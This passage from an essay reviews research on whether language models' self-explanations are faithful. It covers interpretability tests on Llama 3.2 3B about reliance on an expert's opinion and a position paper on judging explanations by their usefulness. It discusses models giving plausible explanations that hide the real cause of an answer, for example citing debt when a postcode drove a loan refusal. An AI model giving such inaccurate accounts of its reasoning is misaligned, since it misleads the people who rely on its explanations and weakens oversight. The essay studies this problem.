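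In Llama 3.2 3B, a pattern in the model's internal numbers very accurately indicated which option the expert had endorsed. Removing this pattern slightly changed which words the model was likely to use at the start of its explanation, but the change was only about 0.28% as large as the change when the expert endorses a different option. When Eftekharizadeh instead removed a pattern calculated from scrambled labels, the effect was 61% to 76% as large as that of removing the original pattern, so most of the original change isn't evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

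A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the edit in that model was about three to twelve times as large as the comparison edits. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the expert's opinion is "not established". The tests may have missed other ways the opinion affected the explanations, and larger models might behave differently.

Which account is right makes no difference to someone reading the explanation, because either way the explanation does not reveal that the expert's opinion decided the answer. Behavioural tests are therefore enough to show whether explanations inform people about the cases tested. The difference matters when nobody can run the test, because there is some reason to trust a model's explanations in new situations if it can draw on the causes of its answers. If it makes up likely reasons instead, its explanations will be most misleading when the real cause is unlikely.

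### Judging reasons by their use

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call for more attention to whether self-explanations help people make good decisions. They find these explanations highly plausible but question whether they are faithful. They also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, because a language model's answer can vary between runs or change when someone removes a comma. Researchers who change the input once and run the model once may therefore mistake this instability for a sign that the explanation is unfaithful.

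The paper suggests that people treat a model's reasons as arguments to evaluate. For instance, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the doctor to decide. Yet the paper states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and presents usefulness as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it.

These positions are hard to reconcile unless we separate reasons about the world from reasons about the model. If a model cites a shadow on an X-ray as a sign of pneumonia, a doctor can look at the X-ray and judge the argument without knowing how the model reached its diagnosis. But someone who is told they were refused a loan because of debt needs to know what the model actually used. If it used their postcode, paying off the debt won't help, however sensible that sounds.

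Arguments that people can check can still mislead them. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. A doctor could therefore find a model's reasons useful and still make worse diagnoses because of them. The paper suggests experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the explanations, including how often people wrongly override good advice, but it reports no such experiment of its own.
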